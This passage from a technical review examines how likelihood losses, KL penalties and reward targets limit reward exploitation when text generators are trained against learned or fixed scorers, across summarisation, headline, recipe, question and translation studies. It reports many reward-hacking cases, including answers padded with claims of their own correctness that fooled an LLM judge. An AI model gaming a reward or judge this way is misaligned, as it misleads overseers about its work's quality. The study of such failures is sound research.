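The annotators were not asked whether the headlines were accurate. For one article, the likelihood baseline wrote "View: the trap of economic recovery in India", and the auto-tuned generator wrote "Will India become the next China?" The second headline is fluent and more sensational, but it may mislead readers about the article. ROUGE-1 hardly changed (34.3, compared with 34.5 for the baseline), which suggests that the headlines stayed on topic, but ROUGE-1 doesn't measure accuracy.

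Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, worked on the same problem in English and paid more attention to accuracy. They trained their scorer to distinguish the more popular half of a set of Daily Mail headlines from the less popular half, measured by comment counts. People had written both halves, so the scorer could not succeed by detecting machine text. Song and colleagues also kept a loss for matching the human headline. They report that people found their generator's headlines more attractive than those of earlier models, with comparable faithfulness. This result supports the general approach, but the study did not test weights that vary by headline.

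### Was it the likelihood term?

Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with the likelihood term preventing reward exploitation, but they do not isolate its effect, because the human evaluation included no generator trained on the sensationalism reward alone. The only evidence that such a generator writes badly is the headline quoted above and the general statement that maximising the score produces unnatural phrases. The 79.4% fluency score would be strong evidence for the likelihood term if such a generator had scored, say, 50%, but weak evidence if it had scored 75%, because there would have been little loss of fluency to prevent.

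Xu and Fung come closest to making the missing comparison, but they use ROUGE-L as the reward and count repeated words instead of collecting human ratings. Their likelihood baseline repeated 9.5% of its words. Training on the reward alone raised this to 13.4%, and mixing in the likelihood loss at λ = 0.97 lowered it to 10.3%, undoing about four fifths of the increase. Penalising repetition in the reward lowered it further, to 4.2%, but that generator still wrote incoherent headlines that ended abruptly.

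The comparison between fixed and auto-tuned weights is also incomplete, because Xu and colleagues do not report the average weight that remained after the 0.1 cut-off, which both generators used. If the auto-tuned generator put more weight on the reward on average, that alone might have made its headlines more sensational. Using a fixed weight equal to the auto-tuned average would have settled this, as would assigning the same set of weights to headlines at random. Xu and colleagues found that the auto-tuned generator's advantage was larger on articles whose human headline was plain, which fits their explanation, but those articles also leave more room for improvement.

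Human judgment also influenced the result. Xu and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 "to remove unnatural phrases" and introduced the 0.1 cut-off after noticing such phrases in the output. Both settings therefore passed a human check before the evaluation began. This is sensible engineering, but it means the experiment shows that a suitable balance exists, not that the scorer alone is enough to find it.

The same scorer supplied the reward, set the weights and determined when training stopped, so its mistakes can reinforce each other. If it underrates a good human headline, the generator trains less on that headline and more on the faulty reward. The design limits this danger because the weight depends on the fixed human headline, so the generator cannot weaken its own likelihood term by learning to write headlines that the scorer overrates.

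### Later ways of adapting the balance

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also used the scorer's mark for each human text, but as a target for the reward:

$$R(y) = -\big(r(y) - r(y^*)\big)^2$$

A headline gets the highest reward, 0, when its score matches the human headline's. An exploit that scores 1 gets −0.01 if the human headline scores 0.9, and −0.81 if it scores 0.1. This removes the exploit's advantage without needing a likelihood term. However, the method doesn't reward headlines for being more sensational than the human ones, so it suits references that already have the desired quality.

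Rita and colleagues tested the target with a learned classifier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to continue film reviews, using the classifier's score for positive sentiment as the reward and real positive reviews as the references. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they included a generator trained on the reward alone. It came close to the highest possible reward, but its naturalness fell nearly to zero. With the target, naturalness was about the same as after likelihood training, and the reviews were more often positive. A 70-billion-parameter language model, rather than people, made these judgements.

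A target controls only what the scorer measures. When Rita and colleagues trained a summariser with a preference model, its summaries scored 4.17 on average, almost equal to the 4.14 of the human summaries, but they averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the human ones. Adding a second target for length fixed this. An unreadable text that scored 4.14 would still receive the maximum reward.

Most recent work on adapting the balance aims instead to teach language models to reason. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that combine a likelihood loss with reinforcement learning. Some set the weights by how often the model is correct, how varied its answers are or how uncertain it is. Others use likelihood training for questions the model cannot solve and reinforcement learning for the rest.

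In *Hybrid Post-Training*, a simple case from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the model answers each question several times, and a program checks the answers. If the share of correct answers is above a threshold, the model trains on that question with reward alone. Otherwise, it trains with likelihood alone. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for likelihood training followed by reinforcement learning. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) applies a gradual version to agents. A supervised loss trains the agent to predict what it will observe next, and the weight on this loss is 1 minus the ratio of the average reward to the maximum reward.

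These rules reduce imitation when the generator does well, whereas Xu and colleagues' method reduces it when the human text does badly. If a program checks the answers, a high reward usually means that the model can solve the problem and no longer needs the example. With a learned scorer, a high reward may instead mean that the generator has found an exploit, and the rule would then remove the likelihood term when it is needed to limit that exploit.

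*SRFT* (2025) weights the likelihood term by $0.5\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the generator's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word. The weight is 0.5 at zero entropy and 0.18 at an entropy of 1. A generator that collapses into a few stock phrases has low entropy, so the likelihood term would become stronger. However, *SRFT* was designed for reasoning, and an exploit made of varied nonsense would raise the entropy and weaken the term.

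Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tried several kinds of weighting under the name CHORD. One version sets the likelihood weight to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero if that is negative. On a test of using software tools, reward alone scored 77.1. This version scored higher with a threshold of 0.5 (78.1) but lower with 0.7 (75.6).

CHORD's most successful version weights each word of the example by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the generator's current probability for that word. This concentrates training on words that the generator finds neither very likely nor very unlikely, so that examples in an unfamiliar style do not disrupt it. The weighting would be a poor protection against drift. Suppose reinforcement learning has pushed the probability of an ordinary word down to 0.01. The plain likelihood loss raises the word's score with a strength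 of 0.99, but with CHORD's weight the strength is only about 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues tested CHORD against a learned scorer, with a language model judging answers to medical questions. Two versions of CHORD scored 80.6 and 81.3, while training on reward alone scored 76.8. But CHORD's answers were also much longer, at 1,395 and 1,128 tokens, compared with 685 for reward alone and 550 for the expert examples. The extra length may have made the answers more complete, or the judge may simply have given long answers higher scores. Without human ratings, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

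*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. It trained a language model on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, using a judge's marks against a list of criteria as the reward. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for remarks about their own correctness or compliance. When the same judge regraded those answers under instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Likelihood training came only before reinforcement learning in this run, so the result is not evidence against keeping a likelihood term throughout. The example answers may have contributed to the problem, because a stronger model had written them to satisfy the criteria.

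## Other experiments for and against the likelihood term

The main study did not ask people to rate a generator trained on the reward alone, so it could not measure how much damage the likelihood term prevented. Paulus and colleagues had made that comparison two years earlier, but they used ROUGE-L as the reward instead of a learned scorer.

### Three summarisers

Paulus and colleagues trained a summariser on likelihood, using 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Starting from that model, they trained two more, one on the reward alone and one on the mixed objective with λ = 0.9984. Five crowdworkers rated each system's summaries of 100 test articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which system produced each one.

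| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. They tended to break into fragments towards the end, such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." in a summary about a Formula 1 race. That summary still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 44 for the mixed summariser's version. A rule stopped all three systems from writing the same three-word sequence twice, which would have hidden repetition, another common symptom of exploitation.

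The two reward-trained summarisers had the same starting point, reward and learning rate, so the likelihood term is the obvious explanation for their 2.9-point gap in readability. The mixed summariser's lead of 0.28 over likelihood training is less certain. Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues later collected the same number of ratings on the same scale for *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018), and their 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.17 for each system. If the earlier ratings were equally noisy, the interval for a difference between two systems would be about ±0.24, only slightly smaller than the lead of 0.28.

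The likelihood term can have a large effect with only 0.16% of the weight because, in self-critical training, the size of each reward update also depends on the difference between the sampled summary's score and the greedy one's. If the sampled summary scores 0.05 higher, the reward has about 31 times the weight of the likelihood term for that update, rather than 624 times. If the two scores are equal, only the likelihood term has any effect. The reward updates also point in different directions from sample to sample and partly cancel out, while the likelihood term consistently pushes the model towards ordinary prose.

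The mixed summariser was more readable, but its reward, ROUGE-L, rose only 39% as much as it did with reward-only training. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, mixed training with the same λ achieved 94% of the reward-only gain. Paulus and colleagues did not collect human ratings there, so it is unclear whether the mixed summaries were still more readable or whether the likelihood term was too weak to matter.

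A readable summary can also be inaccurate. The mixed summary of the Formula 1 article contains the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but false. The summariser trained only on likelihood made up a different fact about the same driver. A likelihood term can restore that summariser's fluency, but it has no obvious way to correct that summariser's factual errors.

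### Later summarisers

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) used the same news dataset and a different summariser in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. They write that all their reinforcement-learning runs used the mixed objective. One run with ROUGE-L as its reward scored 2.14 out of 10 for readability, far below even the reward-only summariser of Paulus and colleagues.

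Scialom and colleagues built a reward from question answering to replace ROUGE. A program removes a name from a sentence in the article, and a question-answering model then predicts the name from the summary alone. One part of the reward measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and another is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. In the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readability, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-L. Scialom and colleagues combined both parts with ROUGE-L, using either equal weights or weights fitted to those ratings. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles.

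| Reward | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| (Human summaries) | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Fitting the combined reward's weights reduced ROUGE-L's share from 33% to 23%, and readability rose by a full point. The runs with and without fitted weights both used λ = 0.5, so the likelihood term had the same nominal weight in each and the improvement came from the reward.

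Scialom and colleagues go further and conclude that with a better reward they do not need the likelihood loss to keep summaries readable, but their own results do not support this. With the combined rewards, they tried λ values of 0.5 and 0.9984 and got their best results with 0.5. That value gives likelihood over 600 times as much weight relative to reward as 0.9984 does, so a heavier likelihood term seems to have helped.

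The paper does not state λ for the ROUGE run, which makes the collapse hard to interpret. If λ was 0.9984, the same nominal weight that protected one summariser failed to protect another. ROUGE-L rose by 4.2 points in this run, compared with 1.4 for the mixed summariser of Paulus and colleagues and 3.6 for their reward-only one. By that measure the run resembles reward-only training, whatever its λ. The summaries also often began sensibly and then degenerated into nonsense, as would be expected from teacher forcing.

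Scialom and colleagues also trained summarisers on a mixture in which half the articles had no reference summary. The likelihood loss and ROUGE-L both need a reference, so only the question-answering reward applied to that half. Readability was 6.60, 6.40 or 6.89, depending on where the extra articles came from, compared with 6.96 without them. Relevance rose in all three cases, to as much as 6.80. So a generator can apparently be trained without the likelihood term on much of its data, with little loss of readability, if the term still applies to the rest and the reward is fairly good.

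Kryściński and colleagues kept λ at 0.9984 but wanted summaries that copied less. Their reward was 90% ROUGE-L and 10% novelty, which is the share of three-word sequences that do not occur in the article, adjusted for length. About 30% of the three-word sequences in their summaries were new, compared with 6% for an earlier system that mostly copied. People rated their summaries 6.35 for readability, and those of two earlier systems 6.76 and 6.79. The human evaluation included no reward-only summariser, and writing new phrases is harder than copying a journalist's sentences, so the lower rating may have nothing to do with exploitation.

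### A one-word recipe

Bosselut and colleagues trained a model on cooking recipes to score sentence order, and used its scores to reward a generator that wrote recipes from a title and a list of ingredients. Without a likelihood term, the generator exploited this reward and wrote only "Here." as its recipe for chili grits, a dish with seven listed ingredients.

The scorer was open to this exploitation because it represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so shuffling the words within a sentence does not change the score. The score can therefore reflect the order of the sentences but not their grammar. An earlier version, which rewarded similarity to the human recipe but did not subtract similarity to the reversed recipe, led to "Serve." and "Here's direction." Subtracting the second similarity and adding the likelihood loss each reduced the problem. Bosselut and colleagues do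 not report how often the one-word recipes occurred, so these examples show only that the problem can happen.

These experiments used fixed metrics. A generator trained only on likelihood scored 4.74 on BLEU-4, the usual form of BLEU. Training only on BLEU-4 lowered the score to 1.38, while giving the likelihood loss 1% of the weight raised it to 5.42. With CIDEr as the reward, BLEU-4 was 1.90 without the likelihood loss and 5.10 when that loss had 3% of the weight.

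This large effect isn't reward exploitation, because the generator trained on BLEU-4 ended up worse at BLEU-4 itself. The optimisation seems to have failed. A sampled recipe may share so few four-word sequences with the one human recipe it is compared with that most updates are little more than noise. The likelihood term still gives the generator a reliable training signal, and this benefit of the mixed objective would exist even with a perfect reward.

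Bosselut and colleagues attribute low fluency and low overlap scores to the high values of λ used in earlier work, 1 and 0.9984. Their results support this only for λ = 1. With ROUGE-L as the reward, lowering λ from 0.9984 to 0.97 increased the likelihood term's weight nearly twentyfold but made little difference to BLEU-4, which went from 4.86 to 4.66. With the order scorer, they tried λ between 0.95 and 0.98 and found that the weight mattered even in this narrow range. The scorer couldn't influence the generator if λ was too low, but the generator's language suffered if it was too high.

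Three judges each compared pairs of recipes for 100 dishes. The main generator's reward combined the learned order scorer with BLEU-4, with λ = 0.97. The judges found its recipes more fluent than the likelihood-only generator's in 45% of comparisons and less fluent in 33%. They also preferred its order of steps by 45% to 38%. It had no such advantage over a generator trained on the mixed objective with plain BLEU-1, which counts only single words. The BLEU-1 generator was narrowly ahead on fluency (39% to 37%) and on the order of steps (41% to 40%), even though the order scorer was meant to improve the order. On longer recipes, the main generator did better at using the ingredients and completing the dish, but the two were still nearly level on order.

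These ratings show that a learned scorer combined with a likelihood term can produce text that people prefer to the output of likelihood training. The judges saw no recipes from a reward-only generator, so the ratings do not show what the likelihood term contributed.

In one remaining error, the generator produced an instruction to put a filled strawberry pie in the oven for ten minutes, although the shell was already baked. Bosselut and colleagues explain that the scorer encourages common sequences of steps, and pie recipes usually include baking. Such an instruction is also common in human recipes, so the likelihood term does little to prevent it.

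### Questions that fool their scorers

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, kept a likelihood loss throughout reinforcement learning, and their generators still exploited the scorers. The task was to write a question, given a passage and the answer to be asked for. They used several rewards:

- how well a question-answering system found the intended answer from the generated question;
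- how predictable the question was to a separate language model;
- how likely a discriminator thought it that a person had written the question.

The question-answering reward was meant to encourage relevance, and the language-model reward was meant to encourage fluency. For a passage on the founders of the Methodist church, the generator trained only on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?" The word "anglicans" comes right after the answer in the passage, so the output helped the answering system find the answer even though it wasn't a meaningful question. The generator trained on the language model's score kept repeating a phrase about the founders' writings, presumably because repeated text is easy to predict.

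Three people rated each of 300 questions for fluency and relevance, from 1 to 5.

| Reward added to likelihood | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Question answering and language model | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Both, plus a discriminator updated during training | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| (Human questions) | 4.67 | 4.72 |

The table omits the generator that produced "who in anglicans ?" because people rated only these combinations. Combining rewards seems to have prevented the worst failures. The question-answering reward alone raised the language model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, by 226. When the language-model reward was added, perplexity fell by 16 instead. People still preferred the questions generated before any reinforcement learning.

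Across the rated questions, the question-answering score had a correlation of 0.439 with human ratings of relevance, and the language model's score had a correlation of only 0.355 with human ratings of fluency. The scores could identify the worst questions fairly well but could not separate mediocre questions from good ones. Hosking and Riedel suggest using the scores for filtering finished questions instead of for training.

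After training on the first combination of rewards, the generator's average likelihood loss on human questions in the test set was slightly lower than before, by 0.5. The likelihood term had evidently made human questions more probable, but the questions the generator wrote had become worse, which a loss computed only on human text cannot detect.

Hosking and Riedel do not report the weight on the likelihood loss, and they rescaled the rewards during training, so the effective balance between the two losses is unknown. They also did not train a generator without the likelihood loss, which might have produced much worse text. Their experiment shows that including the likelihood loss does not guarantee good text, but not that the loss was useless or that a larger weight would have failed.

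### A collapse after 150,000 steps

Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents drifted from English because their reward did not require English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied this kind of drift with a translation game. One agent translates French into English, a second translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German, so the English can become a private code. Training with policy gradient and no constraints produced such a code, and the English became repetitive.

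One experiment in the paper added a language model's score to the reward. Unlike the likelihood loss, this score is computed on the generator's own text. Adding it reduced the drift somewhat, but the English no longer kept the meaning of the French, and the generator overused common grammatical words. The generator had learned to exploit the language model's score as well, much as happened with Hosking and Riedel's looping questions.

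In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tested the likelihood term itself in the same game. They trained both agents for the game on the German translation loss, passing gradients back through the English words instead of using policy gradient. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but the runs were long and used five random seeds.

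Without a likelihood term, the German improved and the English collapsed. With one, both held up at first, but at around 150,000 steps the English collapsed suddenly and reproducibly. Increasing the weight on the likelihood loss only delayed the collapse and made the German worse.

The human text came from a general collection of translated talks, while the game used captions of photographs. Lu and colleagues suspected that this mismatch made the two losses conflict, so they measured the angle between the two gradients during training. Early on, the gradients were roughly at right angles on average, so neither loss helped or hindered the other much. When the English collapsed, the gradients began to point in opposite directions. This fits the explanation, but Lu and colleagues concede that they do not know how conflicting gradients would cause the collapse. The conflict might equally result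 from the drift, since a generator that has moved away from human English needs a stronger correction.

As in the question experiment, the likelihood of human text was a poor warning sign of collapse. Lu and colleagues compared the mixed loss with seeded iterated learning, in which a copy of the agent trains on the game and the original then imitates the copy's output. Agents trained with the mixed loss assigned human translations a higher probability than agents trained by seeded iterated learning did, yet only the mixed-loss agents suffered the late collapse. Combining the two methods gave the best English. In the combined method, the copy trained on the mixed loss and the original learned only by imitation, so the original was never updated with two conflicting gradients.

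### Translation with fixed and learned rewards

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports an early test of the mixed objective, with GLEU as the reward and λ equivalent to 0.983. The BLEU score of a single translation model rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data.

They then combined eight English-to-French translators into one system and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. Refinement with the mixed objective raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations averaged 4.82. The researchers suggest that the sample was small, that people may not notice a gain of 0.8 BLEU, or that BLEU does not match what people value. They did not use reinforcement learning in the system they tested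 on Google's own, much larger data.

Adjusting the search to favour longer and more complete translations also produced part of the BLEU gain without refinement. With plain beam search, refinement raised BLEU on the French development data from 30.3 to 32.0. With the adjusted search, the unrefined translator reached 31.4 and refinement added only 0.8, so most of what the translator had learned from the reward was to cover the whole sentence.

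The human rating could have stayed flat because the likelihood term prevented exploitation, because GLEU offered few exploits, or because the translator barely changed. Without a reward-only run, the study cannot distinguish these explanations.

Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German translator on the learned metric BLEURT alone, and it translated hundreds of unrelated sentences as praise for a hotel. They then repeated the training with a likelihood loss added, using several values of λ. As the likelihood loss got more weight, the drop in the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came at λ = 0.4 and 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE improved.

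Among these studies, this is the most direct evidence that a likelihood term can stop a generator from exploiting a learned scorer. The exploit is known, it occurs without the term, and it fades as the term's weight increases. However, Yan and colleagues judged the results with other automatic metrics, not people, and tested the remedy on only one scorer and one translation direction. They did not try it on BARTScore, for example, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. Training on BARTScore alone produced a German-to-English translator that rendered over a hundred test sentences as "Mallorca!" again and again.

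BLEURT is also a relatively easy case because it uses a reference, so the reward and the likelihood loss can both favour the human translation of a training sentence, whereas with the sensationalism scorer they conflict on every plain headline.

Yan and colleagues also tried training on BLEURT alone and stopping before the collapse, an alternative few other studies consider. By then, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had improved more than with the mixed objective, but BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. The likelihood term therefore gave more balanced results, but didn't do better on every measure. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore in the reward also prevented the stock sentences, without a likelihood term.

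### Why the results differ

The table gives the λ each study used, or the equivalent value if the study weighted the losses differently. These values are not directly comparable.

| Study | Reward | λ | Reward-only run | Judge | Result with the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.9984 | Yes | People | Readability 7.04, compared with 4.18 without the term |
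| Scialom and colleagues | ROUGE-L | Not stated | No | People | Readability 2.14, compared with 7.07 for likelihood only |
| Scialom and colleagues | ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted | 0.5 | No | People | Readability 6.96, compared with 7.07 for likelihood only |
| Kryściński and colleagues | ROUGE-L and novelty | 0.9984 | No | People | Readability 6.35, compared with 6.76 and 6.79 for other systems |
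| Bosselut and colleagues | BLEU-4 | 0.99 | Yes | BLEU-4 | 5.42, compared with 1.38 without the term |
| Bosselut and colleagues | Sentence-order scorer and BLEU-4 | 0.97 | Not rated | People | Fluency preferred to likelihood only, 45% to 33% |
| Hosking and Riedel | Question answering and language model | Not stated | No | People | Fluency 3.05, compared with 3.34 for likelihood only |
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | GLEU | 0.983 | No | People | Rating 4.44, compared with 4.46 for likelihood only |
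| Yan and colleagues | BLEURT | 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes | Other metrics | No collapse |
| Lu and colleagues | German translation loss | 0.67 | Yes | BLEU on the English | Collapse at about 150,000 steps |

Every study with a reward-only run found that the likelihood term helped, at least for a time. Most of the discouraging results come from studies that compare the mixed objective with likelihood training alone. Both findings can be true, because a likelihood term can prevent most of the damage a reward would do and still leave the text worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Hosking and Riedel's questions may be an example, and their results are compatible with those of Paulus and colleagues.

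The kind of reward accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Scialom and colleagues kept λ fixed and changed readability by a point just by adjusting the components of the reward. Whether the reward is learned seems to matter less than what it fails to measure. ROUGE-L, a fixed formula, produced the least readable summaries in the table. The question-answering reward that did well there resembles the one that led to "who in anglicans ?", but Scialom and colleagues combined it with ROUGE-L, fitted the combination to human ratings and gave likelihood half the weight.

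Two of the results come without a weight for the likelihood term, which limits how much the weight can explain. Only Yan and colleagues varied it widely with a learned scorer and a known exploit, and they found gradual improvement, as one would expect if the likelihood term limits exploitation. Researchers have often adopted the mixed objective without such a test. *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (2023), for instance, keeps the likelihood loss so that the generator does not drift from its dataset and lose quality.

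Training length may matter as much as λ. A short run can make a weak term look sufficient, as the first 150,000 steps did for Lu and colleagues. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps for English to German and 3,500 for English to Chinese, the two directions with severe collapses. For the three directions into English, it peaked within 550 steps, and those translators stayed sound. Pang and colleagues' BLEURT run, also into English, did only limited damage. Longer training may have allowed the collapses, but the collapses may also explain the later peaks, since a model that finds an exploit can keep raising its score for longer.

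Paulus and colleagues' comparison has a related weakness, because their mixed summariser was more readable than the reward-only one but had also gained less reward. Stopping the reward-only run when it reached the mixed summariser's ROUGE-L score would have shown whether the likelihood term improves the trade-off between reward and readability or only slows the generator's progress along the same trade-off.

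The reference texts limit what the likelihood term can restore. Paulus and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of reference summaries for the same kind of article they tested on. Lu and colleagues' references came from the wrong domain, and their likelihood term eventually stopped limiting reward exploitation. Hosking and Riedel had only one human question for each passage and answer, taken from a dataset built for question answering. Their generator scored 3.34 for fluency before reinforcement learning, compared with 4.67 for people, so its questions would have been mediocre even if the likelihood term had fully restored its earlier behavior.

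## Reward over-optimisation and the KL penalty

Several generators in the earlier experiments improved before they got worse. The model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on mathematics, for instance, became far more accurate before its solutions filled up with empty assurances. Researchers working on chat models have measured this rise and fall as a curve of true quality against the generator's distance from its starting point. They usually limit that distance with a KL penalty, which reduces the generator's reward as the distance grows and has largely replaced the likelihood term.

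### The over-optimisation curve

Collecting enough human judgements of quality to trace such a curve would be far too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer.

They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator to raise a small scorer's reward, and tracked the gold score during training. The small scorer's reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

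The horizontal axis of the curve is based on the KL divergence from the reference model. With $\pi$ for the generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, this is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats here because the logarithm is natural. At 10 nats, a text sampled from the generator is typically about 22,000 times as probable under the generator as under the reference model. Gao and colleagues define distance as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

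They also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model writes $n$ answers and the scorer picks one. This involves no training of the generator, and its KL depends only on $n$. It is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. The gold score $R$, measured from the reference model's average, fits a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

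(Gao and colleagues write α and β for the coefficients, but β is also the usual symbol for the strength of the KL penalty.)

In both formulas, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

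For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted scorers of every size, while $b$ fell as the scorers grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect. In an invented example with $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from a third to a quarter moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 20.1 and doubles its height.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then found that it still fit when they tested it up to $n$ = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

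Random error in the scorer is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality, so quality keeps rising as long as the score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to off-support text. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer improves them. They connect this kind of error with $b$ and random error with $a$.

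Training scorers on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. There was also weak evidence that scorers with equal validation loss were equally robust. That may hold for scorers of one family trained in the same way, but it fits poorly with Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where more accurate judges were not exploited less.

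In this experiment, the gold scores of a 6-billion-parameter generator and the 1.2-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same KL, even though a larger generator could be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less.

The curve relies on the gold model's scores, so bad text that the gold model scores highly counts as good. The small scorers were built on the same family of language models as the gold model and may share some of its errors, in which case the curve understates over-optimisation.

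### The same curve with human judges

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already found a similar curve with people as the judges. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a scorer trained on human comparisons. To see how far they could optimise against the scorer, they trained generators with KL penalties of different strengths and had people compare the summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts.

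After light optimisation, people liked the summaries better than those from the unoptimised model. With more optimisation, their approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues published example summaries from a generator at a KL divergence of about 250 nats. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The other summaries follow nearly the same template, even for posts on subjects as different as a broken fridge and an unwanted question about scars. They contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", and usually a misspelt plea for help at the end.

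The language of the summaries broke down, but they still convey roughly what each post is about, probably because the scorer reads the post together with the summary. For a summary at the task's 48-token limit, 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, so the generator gave each token it wrote, on average, about 180 times the probability that the reference model gave it.

Training of the final generators stopped well before this point. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model with ten times as many parameters. The experiment therefore supports using a learned scorer, provided that training stops early enough.

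Fixed metrics can be over-optimised too. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE instead of by a learned reward model, human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

### More comparisons and repeated rounds

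Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the generator on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

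Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as having normally distributed quality and ask how much any method could gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL budget of $K$. The gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Either the KL budget $K$ or the number of comparisons $M$ can limit the gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the reference model adds risk but no gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful budget by 2.3 nats. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the best possible gain by only about 41%.

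They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation. But they optimised by best-of-n and by directly reweighting the reference model's answers, rather than by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget in nats chosen for one method does not apply to the other.

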